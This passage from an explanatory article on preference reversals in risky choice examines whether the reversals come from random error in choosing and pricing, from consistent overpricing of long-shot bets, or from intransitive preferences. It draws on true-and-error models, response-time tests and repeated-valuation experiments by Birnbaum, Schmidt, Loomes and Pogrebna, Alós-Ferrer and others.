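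The fitted model also predicted too many mistakes in money prices. It predicted that participants would put the higher price on the 33% chance of $40 in 39% of cases, but they did so in 18%. Such mistakes were generally more common when people stated probabilities, even though probabilities agreed better with choices. So money pricing was not the noisiest method, although it produced the most lopsided reversals.

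People also did not always price within the bounds that the explanation depends on. Collins and James asked them to price a certain $12 and a zero chance of $12, which Blavatskyy's model says they should price at exactly $12 and $0. About 77% of participants got at least one of the two wrong, and 62% did so by more than a cent. A small tremble could account for some of these mistakes, as it does for clearly inferior choices, but mistakes this common would require a larger tremble.

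## How large are the errors in choosing and in pricing within one person?

When people answer each question only once, researchers must infer error rates from conflicts between their choices and prices. For Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students, this method gave an error rate of 0.46 for choosing and zero for pricing. If people answer the same questions again, researchers can estimate the error rate for each task using only the answers to that task.

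### Asking the same question twice

With a choice error rate of r and independent errors, exactly one of two answers to the same choice is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). This is the switching rate, and it is the same whichever bet the person prefers. Solving for r gives:

r = [1 − √(1 − 2 × switching rate)] ÷ 2

If 18% of pairs of answers disagree, r is 0.1.

Schmidt (2012), in *Entscheidungsverhalten unter Risiko* ("Decision-making under risk"), gives an example of why this extra information matters. The example uses two related choices, but the arithmetic is the same for a choice and a price ranking. Suppose that of 100 people, 51 choose the P-bet and price it higher, 23 make a standard reversal, 11 make a non-standard one, and 15 choose the $-bet and price it higher. Two different accounts reproduce these numbers. The last three rows of the table show what each would predict if everyone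 answered again.

| | Errors only | Errors and a real difference between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the P-bet in both tasks | 80% | 67% |
| Prefer the $-bet in both tasks | 20% | 16% |
| Prefer the P-bet in choosing, the $-bet in pricing | 0% | 17% |
| Choice error rate | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Pricing error rate | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Switch between choices | 18% | 25.5% |
| Switch between price rankings | 42% | 25.5% |
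| Make a standard reversal both times | 6% | 10% |

One round of answers gives only three independent proportions, too few to estimate the model's five unknowns. Two of the unknowns are error rates, and the other three are the shares of people with each of four true patterns, since the fourth share follows from the rest. A second round raises the number of possible answer patterns from four to 16, so the data can show that the model is wrong.

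Repeated choices cast doubt on the high error rates estimated from single tables. A choice error rate of 0.46 implies that people would switch in 50% of repeated choices, as if choosing at random. More typical switching rates are between 15% and 30%, which correspond to error rates between 0.08 and 0.18. Schmidt reports 20 tests in which people answered pairs of choice problems twice, and none of the estimated error rates exceeds 0.22. The lotteries were different from those of 1971, and some pairs are harder to choose between than others, but only an unusually hard set of pairs would raise the error rate to 0.46.

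When a person prices the same lottery more than once, we can estimate the noise in their prices in pounds. Suppose each stated price is a fixed sum plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If we subtract one price from another for the same lottery, the fixed sum cancels, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × σ. So if the differences have a standard deviation of £4.24, the error in a single price has a standard deviation of £3. We can also count how often the two bets swap order in price between rounds, and calculate the pricing error rate s with the same formula as for choices.

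### True-and-error models

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed this method into a family of models. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013), he traces them to Lichtenstein and Slovic's model. In these models, each question has its own error rate, which researchers estimate by repeating the question, and people may have any pattern of true preferences, including one that violates a standard theory.

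Take a choice between A and B that a person makes twice, separated by unrelated questions. If p is the probability that the person truly prefers B and e is the error rate, then:

- probability of choosing B both times = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- probability of choosing A both times = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
- probability of switching from A to B = e(1 − e)
- probability of switching from B to A = e(1 − e)

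Birnbaum illustrates the method with made-up sets of 100 pairs of answers. In two of them, 60% of all answers favour B, so a researcher who saw only that percentage could not tell them apart. One set contains 48 switches, and the model fits it with an error rate of 0.40 and a constant true preference for B. The other contains only 20 switches, and the model fits it with an error rate of 0.11 and a true preference for B 63% of the time.

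The model predicts equal numbers of switches in each direction, so it can't fit another of Birnbaum's examples, in which 25 pairs of answers switch one way and only 5 switch the other. This pattern might arise if people learned something between the two questions or grew tired of taking risks.

The time between repetitions also affects the estimated error rate. Birnbaum assumes that a person has one true preference within a block of questions but may have another in a later block. He cites earlier experiments with Bahra in which some people reversed their answers to all 20 choice problems from one block to another. Independent errors would almost never produce this pattern, so these people had probably changed their minds. Counting such changes as errors would overstate the error rate. Repeating a question within minutes avoids this problem, but people may then remember their earlier answer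 and appear more precise than they are.

Researchers have mostly used these models to test rules about choice. In *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) used one to separate true violations of transitivity from errors. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) had people answer each choice problem 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, so he could estimate each person's error rate on each problem. In *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023), 220 people judged each problem four times, and about 3% violated transitivity.

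The 2023 model has two error rates for each problem. A model of pricing would need this flexibility if, as seems likely, people who prefer the P-bet misrank prices more often than people who prefer the $-bet. Estimating two error rates takes more than two answers to a question; four are enough. With two answers, switches in each direction are still equally likely, which leaves only two useful proportions for three unknowns.

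To apply a true-and-error model to preference reversals, we would treat the choice and the price ranking as two questions and ask both at least twice. We would then estimate the share of people whose true pattern is to choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher. Random error could explain the reversals if this share were zero, but a share well above zero would mean that some people reverse consistently.

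One of Schmidt's results shows that the method can detect a stable effect of how a question is asked. Expected utility theory requires people to choose the safer option in both of two related problems or the riskier option in both. In one test, using a model that allows for errors, an estimated 30% of people truly broke this rule in one direction and 2% in the other. When the same lotteries were displayed with one prize split into two entries with the same total probability, the estimates became 0% and 20%.

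### Repetition applied to preference reversals

In *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, Schmidt and Hey (2004) gave people risky decisions on five separate occasions. Participants made choices on three of these and stated selling and buying prices on the other two. Schmidt and Hey extended earlier models of noisy choice to separate errors in choosing from errors in pricing. They attributed a considerable fraction of the reversals to pricing errors, while choice errors played a minor part.

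This is the opposite of what the two-error-rate model implied for the 1971 students, and it is much easier to believe. If people make the wrong choice one time in ten and never misrank prices, only 10% of answers will be reversals. Among the 173 students, 46% of answers were reversals. Most reversals must therefore come from errors in pricing or from a real difference between the tasks.

Schmidt and Hey also conclude that scale compatibility, the extra weight that Tversky and colleagues think payoffs carry in pricing, can't alone explain preference reversals. Two observations support this conclusion. Selling prices and buying prices are both sums of money, so the units of the answer can't explain why Lichtenstein and Slovic's students priced long shots well above expected value only when selling them. A fixed extra weight on payoffs also can't explain why people change their answers when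 a question is repeated.

However, under this conclusion scale compatibility could still play a large role. Extra weight on payoffs could raise the prices of long shots and create the imbalance, while random errors add some reversals of both kinds. Almost no theory without randomness can explain varying answers by itself.

### Separating noise from bias in prices

In a later experiment, Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2009, *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences*) compared choices with three kinds of price: the most a person would pay, the least they would accept, and a price stated against a random counteroffer. They assumed that people judge each lottery's worth in money with a normally distributed error, so noise in choices and prices could be measured in the same units. Noise was generally lowest in choices.

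The difference between tasks may be larger than this comparison suggests. In their model, a choice involves one error, but ranking two bets by price involves an error in each price. Even if all these errors have the same standard deviation, the price ranking is noisier than the choice by a factor of √2.

To measure bias, Hey and colleagues assumed that the true value V and the stated value v are related by

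V = a + bv

where a = 0 and b = 1 mean no bias. They took choices to be unbiased, so a and b describe how prices depart from the values that people's choices imply. Two of the 24 participants answered every question exactly as someone who cares only about average winnings would, which gave them no noise and no bias by any method.

This formula can represent someone asking too much for lotteries in general, but not the bias that would explain preference reversals. As long as b is positive, the lottery with the higher true value also has the higher stated value. To reverse the order, the bias has to be larger for the $-bet than for a P-bet of similar value.

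A researcher could mistake a bias of that kind for noise. Suppose a person's choices imply that a P-bet and a long shot are both worth £8, but this person prices the P-bet at £8 and the long shot at £14 every time. Because the model uses the same a and b for all lotteries, it must predict the same price for both bets. If it predicts £11, it misses each price by £3, and a researcher would attribute the misses to random error. Repeating the questions would show that the person's prices have no random error.

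Hey and colleagues advise using preferences only in the context where they were elicited. This advice is sensible even if we can't say how much of the difference between methods is noise and how much is bias.

### What repetition cannot reveal

Repeating a question measures only the error that varies from one occasion to the next. If someone overprices a long shot by exactly £6 every time, the £6 cancels when we subtract one price from another, so the measured error is zero.

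Switching rates have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the person who prices the P-bet at around £8 and the $-bet at around £6 prices the $-bet higher 26% of the time, so two price rankings disagree 39% of the time. If the act of pricing raises the $-bet's prices to around £10, the person prices it higher 74% of the time, but two rankings still disagree 39% of the time. A switching rate of 39% fits an error rate of either 0.26 or 0.74, and modellers choose the lower figure by assuming that people are right more often than wrong. If most of a person's price rankings are wrong, they will therefore take the wrong ranking for the person's true preference.

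We could avoid this by taking the person's repeated choices as their true preference and counting every price ranking that contradicts them as an error. But then a constant bias counts as error too. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet all three times they are asked to choose, and prices the long shot higher both times they are asked for prices. By this rule, they made two pricing errors and no choice errors, even though their answers never changed. So even if most reversals are "pricing errors", we still don't know whether prices depart from people's choices at random.

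Selling and buying prices can't show on their own how large a person's errors are, because they answer different questions. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point in its title. A person may have consistent reasons for asking more to sell something than they would pay to buy it.

A version of prospect theory in Schmidt's dissertation gives one such reason. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Someone selling a lottery ticket compares the sale with keeping the ticket, so they experience a loss if the ticket would have won more than the sale price. That loss could be very large for a long shot.

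Suppose the P-bet is a 0.8 chance of £12 and the long shot is a 0.2 chance of £48. Suppose a person values a gain of £*z* at *z* to the power 0.9, and a loss of the same size counts twice as much. This person chooses the P-bet. Their selling prices are £10.92 for the P-bet and £15.19 for the long shot, so they make a standard reversal. Their buying prices are £8.20 and £4.33, which are consistent with their choice.

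The person in this example priced both bets exactly, with no randomness. A researcher who treated the two prices for each bet as noisy readings of one value would nevertheless estimate the noise (the difference between the prices divided by √2) at £7.68 for the long shot and £1.92 for the P-bet. The long shot would wrongly appear much harder to price.

A better way to separate noise from bias is to look at people who never change their answers. Schmidt describes an experiment with Neugebauer that tested expected utility theory this way. People answered each of 28 pairs of choice problems three times. In 25 of the pairs, violations of the theory were less common among people who gave the same answers every time than among the rest, and the difference was significant in 20. We would expect this if many violations are random errors.

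But some people who never changed their answers still violated the theory. If the error rate is 0.2 in both problems, only about 3% of these people should do so by chance. In nine of the pairs, none of them did, but in three others, more than half did. Each pair had only 8 to 19 consistent people, but errors at that rate would hardly ever produce so many consistent violations.

The same check would work for preference reversals. People who always make the same choice and always rank the prices in the same order should almost never reverse if reversals are random errors, but should still reverse if pricing has a constant bias. Loomes and Pogrebna found that choices and valuations were each highly regular but conflicted with each other.

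## How much of the reversal pattern is overpricing, underpricing or intransitive choice?

A person whose choices and prices are stable can still reverse. They may overprice or underprice bets relative to their choices, or their choices may form a cycle, as regret theory allows. Tversky and colleagues separated these explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sure sum.

### A sure sum between the two prices

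Suppose someone chooses a 0.8 chance of £12 (the P-bet) over a 0.25 chance of £50 (the $-bet), but prices the P-bet at £8 and the $-bet at £11. The experimenter also asks them to choose between each bet and £9.50 for certain, an amount fixed in advance. Given these prices, they should choose the $-bet over the money and the money over the P-bet. They could respond in four ways.

| $-bet or £9.50? | P-bet or £9.50? | Ranking implied by all three choices | Diagnosis |
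|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | £9.50 | none, because the choices form a cycle | intransitive choice |
| £9.50 | £9.50 | £9.50, P-bet, $-bet | $-bet overpriced |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet, $-bet, £9.50 | P-bet underpriced |
| £9.50 | P-bet | P-bet, £9.50, $-bet | both mispriced |

In the first row, the choices against £9.50 agree with both prices, so the reversal comes from intransitive choices. In the second row, the person takes £9.50 instead of a bet they priced at £11. In the third, they turn down £9.50 for a bet they priced at £8. The diagnosis covers only reversals in which the sure sum falls between the two prices.

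Tversky and colleagues concluded that preference reversals occur mainly because people overprice bets with a low chance of a large prize. According to Loomes and Pogrebna's summary, underpricing of the P-bet contributed less, and intransitive choice caused perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect. Tversky and colleagues took this as evidence against regret theory and against theories that keep transitivity but drop other rules of expected utility. They also found a new kind of reversal, in preferences between payments at different dates, and explained both kinds by the extra weight people give to payoffs when setting prices.

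A diagnosis of overpricing does not show whether the price was biased or just noisy. Take the person from the start whose settled values are £8 for the P-bet and £6 for the $-bet, and whose prices scatter around those values with standard deviations of £1 and £3. About 11% of the time, they price the $-bet above £9.50 and the P-bet below it. If they never make a mistake in choosing, they take £9.50 over either bet, and the design classifies all these reversals as overpricing. Random error in prices would therefore produce many reversals classified as overpricing and none classified as intransitive. To tell noise from bias, we still need to compare how often the two kinds of reversal occur, or have people price the same bets repeatedly.

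Noise in choosing can also produce the small share of reversals that look intransitive. Suppose a person ranks £9.50 first, the P-bet second and the $-bet third, and picks the wrong option one time in ten. Of their reversals that begin with a correct choice of the P-bet, 9% will look intransitive, which is within the reported range. In these cases, they wrongly take the $-bet over the £9.50 but rightly take the £9.50 over the P-bet.

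### Payment for the order of the prices

In the Becker procedure, a person names a selling price for a lottery, and a random counteroffer decides whether they sell. Critics had argued that this rewards honest prices only if people evaluate two-stage gambles as expected utility theory requires. Naming a price creates such a gamble, because the counteroffer is the first stage and the lottery is the second if the person keeps it. Tversky and colleagues avoided some of the critics' objections with a different payment rule. At the end of a paid session, they picked a pair of bets at random. Participants had a 50% chance of playing the bet they had chosen from that pair and a 50% chance of playing the one they had priced higher.

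Loomes and Pogrebna object that this rule rewards only the order of the prices. Someone who names £8 and £11 would earn the same by naming £2 and £30, so they have no reason to work out what either bet is worth to them. In that case, it is arguably unsafe to call a price too high or too low.

The objection weakens the split between overpricing and underpricing more than the finding that intransitivity is rare, because a cycle shows up in the choices alone. It also shows only that participants could have named careless prices without losing money, not that they did. In their own experiment, which used the Becker procedure, Loomes and Pogrebna again found large overpricing of the $-bet, but slight overpricing of the P-bet, where the 1990 study had reported underpricing.

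### A cycle the sure sum can miss

Their other objection is that a single preset sum may fall outside the range in which a person's choices are intransitive. Suppose someone finds the $-bet exactly as good as £9 and the P-bet exactly as good as £8, but prefers the P-bet to the $-bet. Their choices form a cycle with any sum between £8 and £9. With £7 they take either bet over the money, and with £10 they take the money over either bet, so their choices are transitive in both cases.

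If this person prices both bets accurately, a preset sum outside the range does not fall between the two prices, and the design leaves the reversal undiagnosed. A more serious problem arises when someone is intransitive and also overprices the $-bet. If they ask £14 for it, a preset sum of £11 falls between their prices, and they choose the £11 over either bet. The reversal is then classified as overpricing, even though it would remain if they lowered their price to the correct £9. Intransitivity could therefore contribute to more reversals than its reported share suggests, although a gap of £1 cannot by itself explain why people price long shots many pounds too high.

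A sum inside the range can also fail to reveal the cycle, because people do not answer the same way every time. Loomes and Pogrebna define a bet's stochastic indifference point as the sure sum at which a person picks the bet half the time. In one of their illustrations, the $-bet's indifference point is slightly above the P-bet's, although the person usually chooses the P-bet over the $-bet. When offered a sum halfway between the two points, the person picks the $-bet over the sum 58% of the time and the sum over the P-bet 65% of the time. Even if the person always chose the P-bet over the $-bet, a single set of three choices would form the cycle only 38% of the time (0.58 × 0.65).

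### Values worked out from choices

Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce (1990), in *The effect on the preference-reversal phenomenon of using choice indifferences*, avoided the problem of the preset sum by letting each person's choices determine it. In this kind of iterated procedure, the experimenter offers a bet or a sure sum, raises the sum if the person takes the bet, lowers it if they take the money, and continues until the two seem equally good. This gives a monetary value for each bet without asking anyone to name a price.

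If people overprice long shots only when they state prices, the values from this procedure should agree with direct choices between the bets. If their preferences are intransitive, the two should still conflict. Loomes and Pogrebna report that conflicts were less common in the first experiment than ordinary reversals with stated prices, but in two of the four pairs of bets they still occurred more often in one direction than in the other. A second experiment hid the iteration better, and the imbalance became even less significant.

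Much of the conflict disappeared when the sums came from choices, which supports the diagnosis of mispricing. The remaining imbalance is harder to interpret because the second experiment had only 21 participants, so a real imbalance could easily have failed to reach significance. Values found by iteration also contain error, because one mistaken choice moves the sum in the wrong direction.

### Are the cycles real?

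*Observing violations of transitivity by experimental methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) looked for cycles in choices alone. Loomes and Pogrebna recount that only a minority of responses were cyclical, but cycles in the direction that would produce standard reversals outnumbered the opposite cycles. This imbalance would be good evidence for regret theory if random error were equally likely to push people into either cycle.

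In *Intransitive cycles*, Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) argued that error could account for the cycles. They ran two experiments. From the first, they estimated how often people made mistakes and how many people held each pattern of preferences. A model that allowed for real intransitive preferences did no better than one that allowed only transitive preferences. The choice patterns in the second experiment also pointed to random error.

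Their argument works because random errors can produce one cycle more often than the other. A person who ranks £9.50 first, the P-bet second and the $-bet third produces the standard cycle by making just one error, choosing the $-bet over the money. If the error rate is 10% in every choice, this happens 8.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). The opposite cycle takes two errors, so it happens only 0.9% of the time. The standard cycle is therefore nine times as common, even though the person's ranking is transitive and every choice has the same error rate.

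But a model with intransitive types can fail to fit better simply because few people are intransitive. So Sopher and Gigliotti's result shows that their data can be explained without real cycles, but it doesn't rule out a small group of people who have them. Something other than error or regret could also cause the cycles. Humphrey describes two suggestions. People may respond to how the experimenter frames the lotteries, or they may give a prize more weight when the display divides its probability into separate entries, which is called event-splitting. Schmidt found a similar display effect in tests of expected utility theory.

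### Equal values, unequal spread

Loomes and Pogrebna give an example in which noise creates an imbalance even though both bets have the same stochastic indifference point and the person picks each of them half the time in a direct choice. The only difference is that choices between the $-bet and money are noisier. As the sure sum rises, the person switches from the P-bet to the money quite abruptly, but from the $-bet to the money gradually.

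Now take a sure sum somewhat above the shared indifference point. The person still picks the $-bet over this sum 27% of the time, but picks the P-bet over it only 7% of the time. If each choice is independent, the probabilities of the two cycles are:

- $-bet over the money, money over the P-bet, P-bet over the $-bet: 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 12.6%
- P-bet over the money, money over the $-bet, $-bet over the P-bet: 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 2.6%

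Among 100 such people, we would expect 12 or 13 to show the first cycle, which matches standard reversals, and 2 or 3 to show the second. With counts of 12 and 3, the usual statistical test would reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the two cycles are equally likely. A researcher might then report a systematic violation of transitivity even though nobody in the group has intransitive preferences.

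The imbalance between the two cycles depends on the sum the experimenter picks. When the person chooses each bet over the other half the time, the cycles' probabilities differ by half the gap between the 27% chance of picking the $-bet over the money and the 7% chance of picking the P-bet over it, or 10 percentage points. At the shared indifference point, the person picks each bet over the money half the time, so both cycles have a probability of 12.5%. If the curves are symmetrical, a sum equally far below that point reverses the imbalance, because the person then picks the P-bet over the money 93% of the time and the $-bet 73% of the time.

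This also applies to the 1990 results. If people overprice long shots, a sure sum between their two stated prices will often be higher than the values implied by their choices. Noise of this kind produces cycles in the standard direction when the sure sum is that high, so some of the 5% to 10% attributed to intransitive choice may be due to where the sure sum fell.

### Looking for cycles that people repeat

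Someone who falls into a cycle by accident is unlikely to do so again, so true-and-error models can separate accidental cycles from real ones. In *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Schmidt used one to look for cycles predicted by regret theory and by majority rule, under which people pick whichever option does better in more events. Very few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and they kept the hypothesis that preferences are transitive. *Risky decision making* (2016) used the same kind of model to test for cycles that should appear if people simplify some comparisons but not others, and found very few truly intransitive participants, if any.

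Other researchers have relied on weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. It avoids reading too much into a single set of answers, but a person with changing moods can violate it without ever being intransitive. Suppose someone is equally likely to be in any of three moods, and ranks the options A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Two thirds of the time they pick A over B, and they pick B over C and C over A equally often. Their majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though their ranking is transitive in every mood.

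### What response times add

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the speed of choices to get around this problem. People generally choose more slowly and make more errors when the options are close in value. An option that someone picks less often and more slowly is therefore probably the one they like less.

In the formal version, a person's strength of preference W is positive when they lean towards option X and negative when they lean towards Y. Each time they choose, W equals their settled strength of preference plus random noise that averages zero. They pick X if W is positive, and they answer faster the further W is from zero. A choice made within two seconds then means that W was above some level k if they picked X, or below −k if they picked Y.

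Suppose that for every time limit, the person picks X within it at least as often as they pick Y within it. Then W is above k at least as often as it is below −k, whatever the value of k. Since the average of W equals

∫₀^∞ [Prob(W > k) − Prob(W < −k)] dk

it cannot be negative, so the person's settled preference does not favour Y. The noise can have any shape, symmetrical or not, as long as it averages zero.

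If each option had a settled value, the average strength of preference at each step of a cycle would be the difference between two values. Those differences would add up to zero around the cycle, so they could not all be positive. A cycle with a revealed preference at every step therefore can't come from one set of values plus noise. It can't come from changing moods either, because averaging each option's value over the moods gives a single set of values again.

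Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this test to two existing experiments, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues and one by Kalenscher and colleagues, in which people made the same choices many times. Each figure below is an average across participants.

| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Answers to each choice | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 21% | 15% |
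| Possible cycles with a revealed preference at every step | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that are intransitive | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the test confirms | 19% | 40% |

One participant in the Kalenscher data chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of cases, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of cases, but chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of cases. These majority choices form a cycle, and the response times met the condition at all three steps. Another participant's majority choices also formed a cycle, but the response times did not meet the condition at one step, so the test was inconclusive for that participant.

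The most common cycles had this same form. People accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance several times in a row, then returned to where they started by taking a much larger prize with a much worse chance. A cycle behind a standard reversal looks similar. The person takes the sure sum over the P-bet and the P-bet over the $-bet, both moves towards safety, but then takes the $-bet over the sure sum.

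Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Their theorem assumes we know how often and how fast a person would pick each option over an unlimited number of choices, and these data have far fewer. If someone is indifferent between two lotteries and equally quick to pick either, the condition, applied directly to 20 raw answers, will hold in favour of a given lottery about 18% of the time. The test could therefore easily get a weak preference backwards, and one such error is enough to turn a ranking into a cycle. The test also needs response times to depend only on strength of preference, so it would mislead if people picked eye-catching prizes faster for some other reason.

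These results are still a reason to doubt that every cycle is an accident. They are weaker evidence about preference reversals, because the lotteries had similar prizes and probabilities, no option was certain or nearly certain, and nobody stated a price.

### Slower choices in reversals

Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals: Time and Again*, timed people's choices in an ordinary preference reversal experiment. People took longer over choices that were part of a reversal. When their choice and prices agreed, they took longer if they chose the long shot. The paper attributes both results to noisy evaluation of the lotteries combined with overpricing of long shots.

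Suppose that pricing adds £5 to the value of every long shot. Someone who values the P-bet at £8 and the long shot at £2 prices them at £8 and £7, which agrees with their choice. Someone who values them at £8 and £7 prices them at £8 and £12 and makes a standard reversal. The second person's choice was closer, so it should have taken longer. Overpricing therefore removes close choices of the P-bet from the consistent group, but it leaves close choices of the long shot there, because a higher price for the long shot still agrees with choosing it. Consistent choices of the long shot should therefore be slower on average than consistent choices of the P-bet.

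Noise without overpricing would explain the first result, since people make more errors when two bets are close in value. It could explain the second only with a further assumption, such as that people who prefer P-bets have stronger preferences than people who prefer long shots. The strength ratings that Lichtenstein and Slovic collected are hard to reconcile with either explanation, because students who chose the P-bet felt just as strongly about it whether or not their prices later contradicted that choice, though response times may reveal hesitation that a four-point scale misses.

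## What remains once the noise is averaged out?

Slow choices suggest that people are unsure, but they don't show what people would typically answer if asked many times. Loomes and Pogrebna had the same people repeat both choices and valuations to see how many reversals remain when medians replace single answers.

### Values worked out from choices

Their first experiment had 101 online participants. The P-bet was a 0.7 chance of £15, and the $-bet was a 0.3 chance of £40. Participants chose four times between each bet and each of nine sure sums, from £4 to £12, and eight times between the two bets.

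Nobody named a price. Loomes and Pogrebna instead estimated each person's stochastic indifference point for each bet from the number of times they picked it:

indifference point = £3.50 + £0.25 × number of times the person chose the bet over a sure sum

Someone who always prefers the P-bet to £7 or less, and always prefers £8 or more to it, chooses the bet 16 times, and the formula gives £7.50, halfway between £7 and £8. A person who wavers between £6 and £10 but also chooses the bet 16 times gets the same estimate, so slips in opposite directions cancel out.

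Values found this way mostly agreed with direct choices. Only ten of the 101 people had indifference points that contradicted their majority choice between the bets. Nine of the ten contradictions were in the standard direction, and none was larger than £1.50.

### Choices and stated values from the same people

The second experiment had 184 participants and used the 0.8 chance of £12 and the 0.25 chance of £50. The choices followed the same plan, with sure sums from £4 to £11. This time, participants also stated a value for each bet on four occasions under the Becker procedure.

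Loomes and Pogrebna made the valuation task as similar to a choice as they could. The instructions did not mention prices, buying or selling. Participants moved a slider until two boxes showed amounts 10p apart. Confirming £7.50 and £7.60, for example, meant they would rather play the bet than take £7.50, but would rather take £7.60 than play. The slider always started at zero, which should have lowered values if it had any effect.

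The table sorts people by their majority choice between the bets and by which bet they valued more. It leaves out ties.

| | Values worked out from choices | Medians of four stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P, valued P higher | 121 | 24 |
| Standard reversal | 12 | 117 |
| Non-standard reversal | 1 | 1 |
| Chose $, valued $ higher | 32 | 34 |

Both columns use the same choices, so they differ only in the method of valuation. Of the 117 people who made standard reversals with their stated values, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times. Of those 102, 85 made strong reversals, with a median value for the $-bet above £12.

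Nearly all of the change came from the $-bet, whose average value was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when people stated it. For the P-bet, the averages were £8.18 and £8.87. For 94% of participants, the stated value of the $-bet was higher than the value implied by their choices.

The method can't record an indifference point much above £11, the highest sure sum on offer, so it could understate how much some people valued the $-bet. But this could explain only part of the gap, because people chose the $-bet over £11 only 15% of the time. Even if they had kept choosing it that often against every sum up to £50, its average value would have been only about £12.30. The method also can't record values below £3.50, and people chose £4 over the $-bet 29% of the time, so the true average could also be lower than £6.55.

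A few people may have misunderstood the valuation task. Eight always valued the $-bet at its full £50, and seven of them also valued the P-bet at its full £12. Without these eight, the average stated value for the $-bet would still be about £16.90.

The range of sums on offer is harder to rule out as a cause. When people chose between a bet and a sure sum, the sum was never more than £11, but when they stated a bet's value, they could go up to £50. Narrowing the range of allowed prices lowers the prices people give long shots, so a narrow range of sure sums may also have made the $-bet seem less valuable. But this can't explain the direct choices between the two bets, where no sure sum was on offer and 127 people chose the P-bet every time.

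### More lopsided than noise allows

A person's four stated values varied more for the $-bet, the long shot, than for the P-bet, with standard deviations averaging £4.32 and £0.88 respectively. Noise explanations rely on this kind of difference, but it is too small to account for the reversals.

Someone with the sample's average values from choices would value the P-bet at £8.18 and the $-bet at £6.55. If their stated values scattered symmetrically around these figures by the average amounts, a single pair of values would put the $-bet first about 36% of the time. Averaging four values for each bet would reduce this to about 23%. Among people who mostly chose the P-bet, the actual figure was 81%, even after taking medians.

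The two-error-rate model can't produce such an imbalance either, because under it the ratio of the two kinds of reversal can't exceed the ratio of people who prefer the more popular bet to people who prefer the other. In this experiment, 144 people mostly chose the P-bet, 35 mostly chose the $-bet and five split their choices evenly. If people's more frequent choices reveal their true preferences, the limit is about 4 to 1, and at least 23 of the 118 reversals should have been non-standard. Only one was. Loomes and Pogrebna don't calculate the 4-to-1 limit, but it follows from their counts.

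Models with more detailed errors also fail. Under symmetric pricing errors or random preferences, people who always choose the P-bet should give the $-bet the higher median price at most half the time. Yet of the 127 people who chose the P-bet all eight times, 102 gave the $-bet the higher median. In Blavatskyy's 2009 model, the medians of repeated prices should settle near the value implied by a person's choices, but they were almost £12 above it.

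Shi (2025), in *Preference Uncertainty*, tested noise explanations on these data. For each person, Shi estimated a single rule that turns differences in value into choice probabilities, then used it to predict both choices and valuations. The rules included a standard logistic curve and two versions of Blavatskyy's model. A single rule for both tasks predicted fewer reversals than were observed and a smaller imbalance between the two kinds.

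In another experiment, Shi measured people's uncertainty directly. Participants chose nine times between a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80. They also valued each bet by comparing it with other options, where they could pay a small fee to pick an option themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. The range over which a person left the decision to the computer showed how unsure they were. Reversals made up 47.5% of the results, with 9.3 standard reversals for every non-standard one. In simulations that used the same noise for choosing and valuing, the ratio was never much above 3 to 1. Allowing each task its own noise raised it to around 4 to 1 and brought the total number of reversals close to the observed total.

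The smaller imbalance that remained when Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices is easier to explain as noise. They thought the splits between standard and non-standard reversals, 9 to 1 in the first experiment and 12 to 1 in the second, were unlikely to be chance. That is true if we expect equal numbers of each kind, but most people preferred the P-bet, so more people could make a standard reversal. If people who prefer either bet are equally likely to have their indifference points in the wrong order, we would expect about four standard reversals for every non-standard one in the second experiment, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about a quarter of the time. In the first, where 85 people mostly chose the P-bet and 14 mostly chose the $-bet, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur more than half the time.

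Some of these contradictions may be real cycles of preference, like those that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) identified from response times. Even if all of them are, they involve only 7% to 10% of participants, whereas 64% reversed when they stated values.

### Is a price the end of a search?

People might price a bet by making a series of choices in their heads. Johnson and Busemeyer proposed a model of this process, called sequential value matching, in 2005. It builds on decision field theory, in which a person gathers evidence for each option over time until they are ready to decide. To price a bet, the person raises or lowers a sum of money until neither it nor the bet seems clearly better, then states that sum. This is much like the search that Blavatskyy and Köhler suggested.

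The starting point matters because the search tends to stop when it first reaches a sum that is hard to compare with the bet. Johnson and Busemeyer suggested a start halfway between the bet's two payoffs, which is £6 for the P-bet and £25 for the $-bet. Suppose someone can't easily compare the P-bet with sums between £7 and £9, or the $-bet with sums between £4 and £10. They search upwards from £6 for the P-bet and stop near £7, then search downwards from £25 for the $-bet and stop near £10. They therefore price the $-bet higher, even though the middle of its range is £7, compared with £8 for the P-bet.

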